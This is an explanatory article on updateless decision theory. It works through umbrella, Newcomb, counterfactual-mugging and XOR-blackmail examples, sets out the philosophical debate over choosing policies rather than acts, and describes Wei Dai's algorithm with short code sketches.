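# Updateless decision theory: choosing policies, and doing without phenomenological bridging rules

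## What does a decision theory have to settle?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that Wei Dai, a computer engineer and cryptographer, proposed in 2009. In most theories of choice, an agent observes its situation, revises its beliefs and then picks the best available act. A UDT agent starts from the beliefs it held before observing anything. It works out which plan for responding to every possible observation has the best expected results, then does what that plan prescribes for the observation it actually gets. The two procedures usually produce the same behaviour, but they can produce different behaviour when someone can predict the agent. They also differ in what the agent has to know about its own place in the world.

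A decision theory here is a rule for ranking options. It has to specify what the options are, which probabilities the agent uses to compare them, and, hardest of all, what depends on the agent's choice.

### Expected utility and updating

Someone planning a long walk has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. The chance of rain is 60%. The walker values staying dry while carrying the umbrella at 5, getting wet at 0, and staying dry with free hands at 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average, so the walker should take the umbrella.

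The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, and the two totals, 5 and 4, are expected utilities. An expected utility is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent prefers an outcome. The gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. If the encumbered walk is worth 4, the wet one 2 and the free one 8, the order of preference stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4 for taking it.

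Go back to the original utilities, and let the walker look at the sky first. Suppose that a clear dawn comes before 90% of dry days but only 30% of rainy ones. The 60% chance of rain is the walker's prior, the probability before looking. Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior, the probability given what the walker saw:

$$P(\text{rain}\mid\text{clear}) = \frac{P(\text{clear}\mid\text{rain})\,P(\text{rain})}{P(\text{clear})} = \frac{0.3\times 0.6}{0.3\times 0.6+0.9\times 0.4} = \frac{1}{3}$$

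When the chance of rain falls to one in three, leaving the umbrella behind has an expected utility of about 6.7, so the walker leaves it. After a cloudy dawn, the same calculation gives a 91% chance of rain, so the walker takes it. In both cases the walker follows the usual procedure of observing, updating, and then choosing the act with the highest expected utility.

### Where causal and evidential decision theory part

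Carrying an umbrella has no effect on the rain, but many acts do affect the things an agent is unsure about. A student might reason that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she may as well not study. This is a mistake because studying raises her chance of passing. A decision theory has to let the probabilities depend on the act, and philosophers disagree about how.

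Evidential decision theory uses ordinary conditional probability. An act's expected utility is

$$EU(A) = \sum_i P(S_i \mid A)\,U(A \wedge S_i)$$

where the $S_i$ are the possible states of the world, and $P(S_i \mid A)$ is the probability of a state given the news that the agent does $A$. Causal decision theory counts only what the act brings about. In the version that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1981,

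$$EU(A) = \sum_i P(K_i)\,U(A \wedge K_i)$$

where each $K_i$ is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on the act. The weight on each hypothesis stays the same whichever act the agent is considering. Paul Weirich, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, puts the contrast as one between efficacy and auspiciousness: an act can produce a good outcome, or it can merely be a sign of one.

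The two formulas agree about umbrellas and exams but disagree about a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds £1,000, and a closed box holds either £1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone or take both. The night before, a predictor with an excellent record forecast the choice and put £1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

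Wolfgang Schwarz works through the case in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, with an agent who is 95% confident in the prediction. By the evidential formula, taking one box is worth 0.95 × £1,000,000 = £950,000, while taking both is worth 0.05 × £1,001,000 + 0.95 × £1,000 = £51,000. With these prizes, taking one box has the higher value whenever the predictor's reliability is above 50.05%. The causal formula favours taking both. The money is already in the closed box or it isn't, so let *x* be the probability that it is there. Taking one box is then worth £1,000,000 × *x*, and taking both is worth exactly £1,000 more, whatever the value of *x*.

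The argument for taking one box is that nearly everyone who does so leaves with a million, while nearly everyone who takes two leaves with a thousand. To argue for taking both, Schwarz imagines a friend who has seen inside the closed box. Whatever the friend saw, they would advise taking both. On this view, the wealth of one-boxers proves little, since people who fly business class are also richer than average, but flying business class did not make them richer. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 39% of the 1,071 people who answered this question favored two boxes, 31% favored one, and about as many gave some other answer, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*.

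Weirich explains that a causal decision theorist can grant that a rational person who expects to meet Newcomb's problem should cultivate a disposition to take one box, and still hold that taking one box is irrational when the time comes. The causal theorist thus judges the disposition and the act separately, whereas a UDT agent scores the disposition and acts on the result.

### Inputs, policies and predictors

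Such a disposition is called a policy. A policy maps every input the agent might receive to the output the agent would give, where an input is the string of data, including memories, that reaches the agent's decision algorithm. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), a short formal restatement, Tyrrell McAllister writes a policy as a function *f* from a set of inputs to a set of outputs. The number of policies is the number of outputs raised to the power of the number of inputs. The walker has two inputs (a clear or a cloudy dawn) and two outputs (take or leave the umbrella), which makes four policies. With ten inputs and the same two outputs, there would be 1,024.

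The walker can score all four before dawn, using only the prior:

| After a clear dawn | After a cloudy dawn | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| take | take | 5.0 |
| leave | leave | 4.0 |
| leave | take | 5.9 |
| take | leave | 3.1 |

Under the winning policy, a clear dawn followed by a dry day is worth 10 and has probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A clear dawn followed by rain is worth nothing. A cloudy dawn is worth 5, because the walker then has the umbrella, and has probability 0.46. The policy's expected value is therefore 3.6 + 2.3 = 5.9. It prescribes exactly what the updating walker did, but we can calculate its value without using a posterior.

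Choosing a policy and updating first agree here because what the walker does after a clear dawn makes no difference to what happens after a cloudy one. The total therefore splits into one sum per input, and the walker can maximise each sum separately. Updating does the same, except that it divides each sum by the probability of its input, which doesn't change the ranking of acts. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, an entry in an online reference work, claims more generally that the two methods lead to the same policy in normal problems and may differ only in some problems like Newcomb's.

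A predictor can make an agent's payoff in one situation depend on what the agent would output in another. A predictor is anything, such as a person, a brain scanner or a program, whose behaviour depends on a forecast of what the agent would output on some input, possibly one the agent never receives. Newcomb's problem has a predictor but only one input that matters, so there is no such effect between situations, and choosing a policy amounts to choosing an act.

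### Agents and worlds as programs

It is still odd that a choice made today bears on a forecast made last night. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, deals with this by changing what counts as the agent. Dai asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm, a piece of source code S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output Y. The reader can't settle what to do by answering "Run S", because the question is what S should be.

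Code of this kind behaves like arithmetic. Every calculator that correctly multiplies 7 by 8 shows 56, and no calculator causes the others to show it. Likewise, if S returns Y on input X, every program that runs S on X gets Y, whether it runs on the agent's own hardware or ran on the predictor's computer the night before. The agent's decision is then a fact about what a computation outputs. Dai extends the point to programs that do not contain S but contain something logically tied to it, such as a differently written routine that always gives the same answer, or one that returns only the first bit of S's output. So the predictor does not need a perfect copy of the agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, started from a similar idea in a rival proposal, timeless decision theory. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), he summarizes it as the rule that an agent should choose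 as if it controlled the output of an abstract computation.

The world can get the same treatment. A world program is a possible world written as a computation that runs without outside input and may contain the agent's algorithm somewhere inside it. Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, gave a tiny one for Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. Spelled out a little more fully, it amounts to this:

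```
def world():
    prediction = agent()
    closed_box = 1000000 if prediction == "one box" else 0
    choice = agent()
    extra = 1000 if choice == "two boxes" else 0
    return closed_box + extra
```

The program runs `agent()` twice, once as the forecast and once as the choice. The world returns 1,000,000 if `agent()` returns "one box" and 1,000 if it returns "two boxes". The puzzle's other two payoffs, 1,001,000 and 0, cannot occur, because a fixed function with no input cannot return different values from the two calls.

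A causal theorist can accept every line of the program and still take both boxes, by holding `prediction` constant and varying only `choice`. The case for taking one box requires a further step: varying both calls together because they are the same computation. UDT takes that step, and the code only makes it easier to see.

An agent seldom knows which world it is in. In this setting, it is uncertain which of many programs describes the world, and its prior assigns a weight to each. Slepnev's program also labels the agent, which helps the reader but is unrealistic. A program for a physical universe would track particles and fields without naming the agent. A commenter under Slepnev's post granted that the agent cannot see where the world program ends and the agent begins, though a human reading the code can.

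### Where UDT came from

The theory grew out of arguments on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky opened in February 2009. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* gives the dates. On 19 March Vladimir Nesov posted *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a puzzle in which a predictor tosses a coin and then asks an agent for money. Had the coin landed the other way, the predictor would have rewarded the agent only if the agent would pay when asked. Dai's post followed on 13 August. Yudkowsky had not yet published timeless decision theory, and Dai tried to combine ideas from the forum with some new ones into an alternative. The name "updateless" came later. Arbital credits Dai and Nesov jointly with inventing the theory.

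Dai sent an early version of updateless decision theory to a mailing list in 2006. The philosopher David Gauthier had already argued in 1994 for making decisions by selecting a whole policy.

Most of these texts were written with the design of artificial agents in mind, which is why they so often mention source code, copies and subroutines. According to LessWrong's wiki entry on UDT, the work matters for safety because an AI that would want to bind its later self to a different choice than it would otherwise make has an incentive to rewrite itself, which is risky. Dai's own interest was broader. In the discussion under *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012), Dai recalled writing the earliest item on the list in 1997, with no interest in AI, while wondering how people would handle probabilities once someone could copy minds. The list also includes the problem of specifying an agent that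 cares about an external world and not just its own sensory inputs.

Two questions remain about updateless decision theory (UDT). The first is why an agent should choose a policy by its prior and keep to it, rather than observe, update and then choose an act. The second is how an agent with a description of a whole world locates itself in that world, and whether doing so requires a bridging rule that matches physical states in the description to the agent's own experiences.

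## Why choose a policy instead of an action?

In the umbrella example, it made no difference whether the walker chose a policy before dawn or an act after it, but in Nesov's counterfactual mugging the two methods lead to opposite choices. In Dai's version, from *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and if so gives the agent $10,000. Suppose the coin has come up heads. The predictor explains the arrangement and asks for the $100, and nothing else will ever depend on the agent's answer.

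### Before and after the toss

Only one input calls for a decision, so there are two policies to compare: pay on heads, or refuse. If utility is proportional to money and the predictor makes no mistakes, their values before the toss are

$$EU(\text{pay}) = 0.5\times(-100) + 0.5\times 10{,}000 = 4{,}950 \qquad EU(\text{refuse}) = 0$$

After seeing heads, an updating agent gives tails a probability of zero. This removes the $10,000 from its expected value calculation, so paying is worth −$100, refusing is still worth $0, and the agent refuses. A UDT agent keeps the original probabilities, so it pays.

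The predictor doesn't have to be infallible. If it forecasts correctly with probability *r* under either policy, paying is worth −50 + 5,000*r* and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − *r*), so paying is the better policy whenever *r* is above 50.5%.

The updating agent is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that the choice it would make now for a later situation differs from the choice it will make then. If it heard about the game before the toss, it would want to precommit, or fix its later choice in advance, for example by signing a contract with a heavy penalty for breaking it. It would pay up to $4,950 for such a contract, but after heads it would pay up to $100 to get out of it.

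LessWrong's wiki entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, introduces the idea through a more familiar case, hyperbolic discounting. Suppose someone values a payment at its amount divided by the number of weeks until it arrives. If they are offered $100 in one week or $150 in two, they compare 100 with 75 and take the earlier payment. If both payments are a year further off, they compare about 1.9 with 2.8 and prefer to wait, but their preference will reverse as the dates approach.

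That person's valuations change over time, whereas in counterfactual mugging only the agent's knowledge changes. The agent wants money just as much throughout and applies Bayes' rule correctly, so its inconsistency can't be attributed to impatience, weak will or bad reasoning.

A related conflict arises in statistics without any predictor. Many econometric methods come with guarantees that hold before the data arrive, such as minimax regret, which minimises the worst possible shortfall. Lim and Park (2026) show in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that in many realistic settings a researcher who has seen the data may want to depart from such a rule. That conflict comes from using a criterion other than expected utility, whereas in counterfactual mugging the agent maximises expected utility at both times and the conflict comes from the predictor.

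In a 2021 blog post, Schwarz, who wrote the decision theory textbook, calls a plan choosable if it would be rational to pick it when the options are whole plans, and implementable if the agent could rationally follow it at every step. For an updating agent, "pay on heads" is choosable but not implementable. Schwarz considers the principle that every choosable plan is implementable, but restricts it to sequences in which the agent learns nothing relevant along the way. Someone can therefore accept that principle and still refuse to pay after seeing heads.

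### XOR blackmail

Updating can also lead an agent to pay when the better policy is to refuse. In XOR ("exclusive or") blackmail, a homeowner has a 1% chance of termites, which would do $10,000 of damage. An honest predictor knows whether the house has termites. It sends a letter if either the house has termites or the homeowner would send $100 on reading the letter, but not both. The letter states this rule and asks for the $100.

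| Policy on reading the letter | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | no letter, lose $10,000 | letter arrives, lose $100 | $199 |
| Refuse | letter arrives, lose $10,000 | no letter, lose nothing | $100 |

Termites are equally common under both policies, but the policy affects when the letter arrives. A homeowner who would pay gets it whenever the house has no termites, and spends $100 for nothing.

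An evidential agent that has just read the letter pays, because it evaluates each action using probabilities conditional on that action. Given the letter, the house must be sound if the agent pays, so paying costs $100, and must have termites if it refuses, so refusing costs $10,000. If the agent had applied the same formula to whole policies before any letter came, it would have chosen to refuse. A causal agent refuses at both times because money doesn't remove termites, so paying costs $100 more whatever their probability.

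In *Binding and Its Consequences*, the philosopher Christopher Meacham (2010) recounts a betting case from Frank Arntzenius in which evidential agents lose money in a similar way. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether the bet will win. An evidential agent that hears "win" would rather win $2 than $1, and one that hears "lose" would rather lose $1 than $2. It therefore bets on the Red Sox every time, with an expected loss of $7 over the ten games. Betting on the Yankees every time has an expected gain of $7.

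UDT therefore pays in counterfactual mugging and refuses to pay in XOR blackmail. Both choices are right from the agent's perspective before it updates. By that standard, an updating causal agent gets only XOR blackmail right, and an updating evidential agent gets both problems wrong.

### Binding and resolute choice

An agent that could bind itself in advance would avoid all these losses. In 2004 Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne used this point to defend ordinary decision theory. They argued that if a rule leads to disaster only when agents cannot bind themselves, that inability is to blame rather than the rule.

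The main example in "Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding" involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve one at a time within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she gains a little by taking the one in front of her. This is true of every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get nearly all of the apple and stay in Eden.

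Meacham rejects the defence. An agent with the power to bind itself has more options, so it faces a different problem, and doing well in that problem doesn't excuse a bad result in the original one. There are also rules that avoid the bad result without any binding. Meacham constructs one, cohesive decision theory, which tells an agent to do whatever it would have bound itself to do. It ranks strategies by

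$$CoEU(CS) = \sum_i ic(w_i : CS)\; iu(w_i)$$

where *CS* is a strategy covering every decision the agent might face, *iu* gives the agent's initial utilities, and *ic(w : CS)* is its initial credence in the possible world *w* on the supposition that it follows the strategy. A credence is a degree of belief. There are causal and evidential versions of the rule, depending on how the agent makes the supposition. Dai's theory speaks of programs and their outputs, which Meacham's does not, but both judge a complete strategy by the beliefs the agent started with.

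Several philosophers had already developed part of this idea. Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice (1990) holds that it can be rational to carry out a plan even when a later step, taken alone, has become unattractive. Gauthier evaluated dispositions and plans, and Michael Bratman's work on intention also gives earlier plans authority over later acts. As Meacham points out, these theories require foresight, willpower, or an actual earlier commitment, whereas cohesive decision theory depends only on what the agent would have bound itself to do. This matters in counterfactual mugging, where the agent may never have thought about predictors and coins until it is asked for the money. A resolute agent that made no plan has none to carry out, but a cohesive agent and a UDT agent still pay.

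An obvious objection is that an agent should act on its current beliefs. Meacham replies that this assumes what it needs to prove. Cohesive theory is unreasonable by definition if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility on current beliefs, but if the theory is correct, an agent that obeys it is already acting reasonably. The agent still responds to evidence, because its strategy prescribes different acts depending on what it has learned. It just doesn't use the new evidence to rank the strategies themselves.

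It is less clear which initial beliefs should count. Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to use whatever credences a person happened to have first, and prefers the credences a person ought to have with no evidence. The rule also has awkward consequences. An alcoholic might enjoy the atmosphere of a bar but expect to give in and drink there. The best strategy is to go to the bar and stay sober. Cohesive theory scores strategies on the assumption that the agent will follow them, so under it the alcoholic should go to the bar, despite expecting to drink there.

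### The case against paying

Someone who has just seen the coin land heads can accept the whole argument about policies and still object that the $10,000 is no longer possible, so paying the predictor $100 would gain them nothing in this world, now or later.

DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* bases the objection on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, which treats a person today and the same person tomorrow as separate decision-makers. They may share values, but they have different evidence, and neither has authority over the other. The earlier self affects what is rational for the later self only in the ways any other agent might. The earlier self may bind the later one by some real mechanism, and should do so when that is beneficial, but merely intending that the later self will pay is not binding. Paying is the best policy for someone uncertain about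 the coin, but the agent is no longer uncertain, so describing the choice as one between policies does not justify paying.

DiGiovanni accuses defenders of policy choice of begging the question, and Meacham accuses their critics of the same thing. Both accusations are right. The expected value is $4,950 using the probabilities from before the toss and −$100 using the updated ones. Both calculations are correct, so we can't use them to determine which probabilities an agent should use after the toss.

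Choosing policies still has a strong appeal, as Parfit's hitchhiker shows. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and offers a lift only if he predicts that the traveller will pay on reaching the city. *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), an explainer by the forum user AlephNeil, values staying in the desert at 0 and rescue at 10, and subtracts 1 for paying. Travellers who would pay end up with 9. If the driver predicts well, nearly all who would refuse end up with 0, and very few are rescued and keep 10. Here the payer benefits from the policy, which makes paying much easier to accept than in counterfactual mugging.

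The writer Joe Carlsmith has asked why a traveller who would gladly rig up a bomb to punish nonpayment shouldn't just pay without the bomb. DiGiovanni answers by imagining that the traveller's mother, who values the traveller's survival just as much, meets the traveller and the driver in the city. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to do it, since her child is already safe. If the traveller's later self is a separate decision-maker, it is in the same position as the mother. The comparison is persuasive only to the extent that one accepts that the two selves are separate, and most people treat their own past promises and plans as binding in a way that a stranger's are not.

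Schwarz (2018) objects on the basis of results. *On Functional Decision Theory* reviews a theory by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that is closely related to UDT, and his objections also apply to UDT. Suppose a blackmailer will keep quiet for $1 about an indiscretion that would ruin you if it came out. The blackmailer predicts people's reactions very well but not perfectly, and you are certain never to face anything similar again. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, you should refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz considers this beside the point, since you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

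Defenders reply that agents who refuse do better. According to Schwarz, that depends on which situations the comparison includes. Among people already facing the blackmailer, those who pay lose $1 and those who refuse lose everything. Refusers do better only if the comparison also counts how rarely they are blackmailed. Schwarz grants that this wider comparison suits an engineer who wants to build an agent with the best lifetime results, but denies that the engineer's choice shows each act of the finished agent to be rational. The engineer's best choice also depends on the agent's surroundings, since somebody might reward causal agents and punish the rest.

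The engineer could also change what the agent wants. A causal agent proud enough to prefer ruin to surrender will refuse blackmail, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave it alone. Schwarz would build a causal agent that cares about others, and accept that it does badly in Newcomb's problem, which hardly ever comes up.

A commenter under Schwarz's review objected that, if the predictor is perfect, the comparison among people already facing the blackmailer includes an impossible case, because no one who would refuse ever receives the threat. Schwarz answered that all the examples involve fallible predictors, so some refusers do get blackmailed. With a very good predictor, though, refusers rarely face the loss, and on average across a population they do better than payers. Schwarz agrees about these outcomes but denies that the population average is the right test. Schwarz thinks a better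 test compares theories across many decision problems, regardless of how those problems arose, but admits to having no proof of this.

### The appeal to stability

UDT's supporters often argue from reflective consistency instead. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would keep its own decision rule when given the chance to rewrite it. An updating agent that expects counterfactual muggings would want to rewrite itself so that it pays. A UDT agent pays without having to rewrite itself.

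In the discussion under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai sketched a simple rule with this property, under which an agent does what its creator would want it to do. The agent imagines that its creator had time to fill in a giant table with the best output for every input, and returns the entry for the input it received. In counterfactual mugging the entry is "give $100", because that output had the highest expected utility when the creator wrote the code. Another commenter called this "pass the buck" decision theory.

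Meacham generalizes the point by calling a decision rule self-recommending if, by its own standard, following it is among the best strategies an agent could adopt. Meacham sets aside agents who expect to forget things, change their values or give in to temptation, since no rule should have to pass this test for them. Even without those cases, causal decision theory fails the test in the example of Eve's apple, and evidential decision theory fails it in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. An evidential agent that sees the contents takes both boxes, the predictor foresees this, and the agent usually leaves with $1,000. Before the agent saw the boxes, its own formula would have recommended taking only the one box, whatever it saw there.

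Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study stability in *Understanding Trust*. They ask when an agent's properties "tile", meaning that the agent preserves them over time, and sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of UDT. These results bear directly on machines that can edit their own code, but they are less persuasive to someone who has already seen the coin land heads. An updating agent in that position doesn't want to become an agent that pays, so the appeal to stability succeeds only if the agent makes the judgment before the toss.

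*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) goes further, arguing that an agent can violate the independence axiom, one of the foundations of expected utility theory, without becoming exploitable. The axiom requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when both are mixed with the same third gamble. The standard argument for it is that agents who violate it will change their minds halfway through a plan, and that others can exploit them. McClennen's resolute agent can have such preferences and avoid this problem by sticking to its plan, which means letting branches that can no longer happen influence what it does now. A UDT agent does the same in counterfactual mugging, although UDT in its usual form still maximises expected utility over policies. The essay also argues that research on UDT has been moving toward the view that the most reflectively stable agents may be ones that violate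 the axiom.

### Commitment, and other reasons to pay

Causal theorists distinguish between disposition and act in Newcomb's problem, and the same distinction lets one accept that the policy is valuable and the payment foolish. On this view, UDT is a theory of which commitments to make, and it does not cover whether a single act would be rational for someone free to choose it. Schwarz could accept all of this, and so could DiGiovanni, who agrees that it may be worth convincing oneself in advance that updatelessness is rational.

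Only part of UDT survives on this reading, as the 2023 post *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* shows most clearly. The post describes an agent that starts with some ordinary theory X and, at the first opportunity, adopts a general commitment to act as it would have wanted to at that time. The result is called "Son of X". Such an agent pays in any counterfactual mugging that begins after it makes this commitment. But the argument gives it no reason to pay if it was "born into" the problem, meaning that the predictor was already asking for money before the agent could commit to anything.

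An agent's commitments also depend on the decision theory it starts with. Suppose the predictor made its forecast before the agent committed itself, and asks for the money afterwards. An agent following son of causal decision theory refuses to pay, since its commitment cannot have caused the earlier forecast. An agent following son of evidential decision theory can still pay, because making the commitment is evidence about the forecast. A UDT agent pays in all of these cases, including those where a policy of early commitment cannot justify paying.

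DiGiovanni adds that people who resolve to be updateless may think they have committed themselves when they have only formed an intention. If they could still decide otherwise, a good predictor would know it, and they would make the sacrifice without getting the reward.

The other three motivations in the 2023 post try to justify paying without an earlier commitment. One is that the agent might care about what happens in the world where the coin landed tails. Paying then costs $100 here and brings $10,000 there. Two explainers from 2010 take a similar view. *Another attempt to explain UDT* says that the decision affects a heads-universe and a tails-universe of equal weight. AlephNeil bases the theory partly on the claim that all outcomes of a random event are real, in parallel universes. If both worlds are real and matter equally, refusing looks selfish. But this makes the case for paying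 depend on a view about what exists, or on an unusual concern for worlds that don't exist. The argument also fails when the predictor replaces the coin with an unknown mathematical fact, because once the agent learns that fact, there is no possible world in which it is otherwise.

If the predictor works by simulating people, an agent that sees heads might be the simulation, and its answer may decide whether a real person receives $10,000. This is another reason to choose a policy, and it could persuade even a causal agent that was born into the problem. But the simulation might be too crude to behave like the original, or might have different goals. If the real agent wants paperclips and the simulated one wants staplers, neither has a reason to help the other. Schwarz rejected a similar argument for refusing blackmail. He replied that a person can be sure of being real and that no choice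 could make them merely hypothetical.

The last motivation for UDT is dissatisfaction with every rival. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and evidential decision theory recommends paying in XOR blackmail. Theories that update also need probabilities for which observer one is, and the post's doubts about these probabilities supply most of the case for UDT. Even so, the post concludes that the different motivations support different versions of UDT, and that none of them clearly supports the purest version.

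### Dai's later doubts

By 2023, Dai also no longer knew whether the theory was on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai (2023) recalls that it once looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once.

One of Dai's reasons concerns indexical values, which are preferences that refer to oneself, here and now. For example, a person may want $100 in their own pocket and not care about the pockets of their counterparts in other branches. UDT's definition of utility excludes these values because it requires preferences that stay fixed whatever the agent observes. Most people seem to have indexical values, which may explain why paying after heads feels so wrong. But an agent that has them and can rewrite itself has a reason to remove them.

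Another problem on Dai's list weakens the argument from stability. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose a population consists mostly of UDT agents with a few causal agents among them, nobody can tell who is who, and agents are paired at random for a single game. The UDT agents reason that most of their opponents will decide as they do, so they cooperate. The causal agents defect, usually against a cooperator, and do better than the UDT agents. A causal agent in that population doesn't want to become a UDT agent, and Dai asks why UDT should then count as an improvement.

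In the comments, a researcher working on a learning theory of agents replied that later results support the intuition behind UDT and many of its verdicts, even if none of the old formalisations is correct. Dai found parts of this plausible but was reluctant to consider it much less likely that UDT had been a wrong turn.

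## How does the original theory compute a choice, and how can it learn without updating?

*Towards a New Decision Theory* sets out Dai's 2009 theory as an algorithm. Its parts are the source code S, an input X, candidate outputs Y, a list of programs, a utility function and a module that supplies probabilities. None of these parts revises beliefs in light of evidence, but the algorithm can still learn from its input.

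### The parts of the algorithm

Whoever writes S builds into it a list of the world programs that the agent cares about, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, and a utility function U. Running a program produces an execution history, which is a complete record of what the program does. U takes a list of histories, one for each program, and returns a number.

When S receives an input X, it goes through the possible outputs one at a time. For each output Y, it estimates how the programs would run if S returned Y on X. It can seldom be certain, so the estimate is a probability distribution P_Y over lists of histories. S then returns the output with the highest value of

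$$EU_X(Y)=\sum_{\langle E_1,E_2,\dots\rangle} P_Y(\langle E_1,E_2,\dots\rangle)\;U(\langle E_1,E_2,\dots\rangle)$$

The distribution comes from what Dai calls "mathematical intuition", a placeholder for whatever lets the agent judge the likely logical consequences of its outputs. McAllister writes this module as a function M(X, Y, E), which returns the probability that the programs have exactly the histories in the list E if the algorithm outputs Y on input X. The module needs only enough information about the programs to produce these probabilities, not their full source code. Dai did not specify how it would work and treated the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty as a stopgap.

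These are unusual probabilities. A world program takes no outside input, so its history is as fixed as the digits of π, and P_Y expresses uncertainty about mathematics. Uncertainty about which program describes the real world enters through U. If the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, U splits into a weight *pᵢ* for each program and a utility *uᵢ* for its history:

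$$U(\langle E_1,E_2,\dots\rangle)=\sum_i p_i\,u_i(E_i)$$

The weights are the prior. In Dai's design they are part of the agent's preferences, and the algorithm never changes them. The general form of U also allows preferences that no set of weights can express, such as wanting an event to happen in at least one of two worlds.

The list may contain only two programs for a puzzle, but for a general theory Dai suggests including every mathematical structure, since we can't rule out the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that all of them physically exist. The theory doesn't depend on this, as the post's author says in the discussion under *Another attempt to explain UDT* that UDT can run on any prior.

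LessWrong's wiki entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, describes the theory as evidential decision theory with one thing removed. An evidential agent calculates expected utility given its act and its observations. UDT1.0, as people now call the 2009 version, leaves out the observations. Because the act is "return Y on input X", the input still determines which decision the agent is making, but it doesn't change how much weight the agent gives each world.

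### Computational and logical consequences

If S returns Y on X, every program that calls S with X receives Y. The agent can then trace the effects through the rest of each program. Dai calls these effects the computational consequences of Y. The logical consequences of Y also include effects on programs that never call S but contain other code whose output is tied to S's output.

In Slepnev's program for Newcomb's problem, the predictor called `agent()` directly, so the agent could trace all the consequences of its choice by substituting its output at both calls. Suppose instead that the predictor runs a routine called `forecast()`, which other people wrote. Substitution now changes only the agent's own choice. To work out that taking one box also fills the closed box, the agent needs to know that `forecast()` and `agent()` always return the same value. This fact about the two pieces of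 code need not appear anywhere in the world program. An agent that traced only computational consequences would treat the forecast as fixed and take both boxes.

The tie to S can be partial. Dai mentions a routine that agrees with S on only some inputs, and a predictor that is usually right may be tied to S only with some probability. The algorithm handles all these cases the same way, through P_Y.

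### Running counterfactual mugging

Dai's program for counterfactual mugging starts the agent with $100. Slightly condensed, it is:

```
def world(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads" and S("heads") == "pay":
        balance -= 100
    if coin == "tails" and predict(S, "heads") == "pay":
        balance += 10000
    return balance
```

The two values of `coin` give two world programs, each with a weight of one half. Suppose S has received the input "heads" and is evaluating the output "pay". In the heads program, the first test calls S on this input and gets "pay", and as a computational consequence the balance falls to 0.

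The tails program never makes that call. It runs `predict`, which receives S's source code as data and may analyse the code without running it. The agent has to examine `predict` to judge what it would return. If the predictor is perfect, the same output logically implies that `predict` returns "pay" and the balance rises to $10,100.

| Output on "heads" | Balance in the heads program | Balance in the tails program | Expected utility |
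|---|---|---|---|
| pay | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

As before, the predictor can be fallible. Paying is better whenever the probability that `predict` returns "pay" is more than one percentage point higher if S pays than if S refuses, so the mathematical intuition module only has to find a slight connection between the two pieces of code.

An updating agent would give the tails program zero weight after seeing heads. Dai's algorithm may ignore a program only if the program never calls S with the current input and is also logically independent of S's output on that input. The tails program can meet the first condition, but it fails the second.

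A program that meets both requirements can stay in the calculation. According to *Another attempt to explain UDT*, such worlds "only add a constant term" to the sum, so they can't affect which output has the highest total. The post says that this takes the agent's knowledge into account "magically", and one commenter objected to that word but agreed with the rest. Another suggested that considering only the programs that the output can affect replaces Bayesian updating, and the author confirmed this.

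### Why the best policy behaves like a Bayesian

In the umbrella example, the walker could maximise one sum per input, and the same method gives a general proof. Let *p(w)* be the prior weight of world *w*, and let *o(w)* be the input that the agent receives there. Let *u(w, y)* be the utility of *w* if the agent outputs *y* in it. A policy π has the prior value

$$V(\pi)=\sum_w p(w)\,u\big(w,\pi(o(w))\big)$$

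We can add up the worlds in any order, so we group together those in which the agent receives the same input *x*:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_x\Big[\sum_{w:\,o(w)=x}p(w)\,u\big(w,\pi(x)\big)\Big]$$

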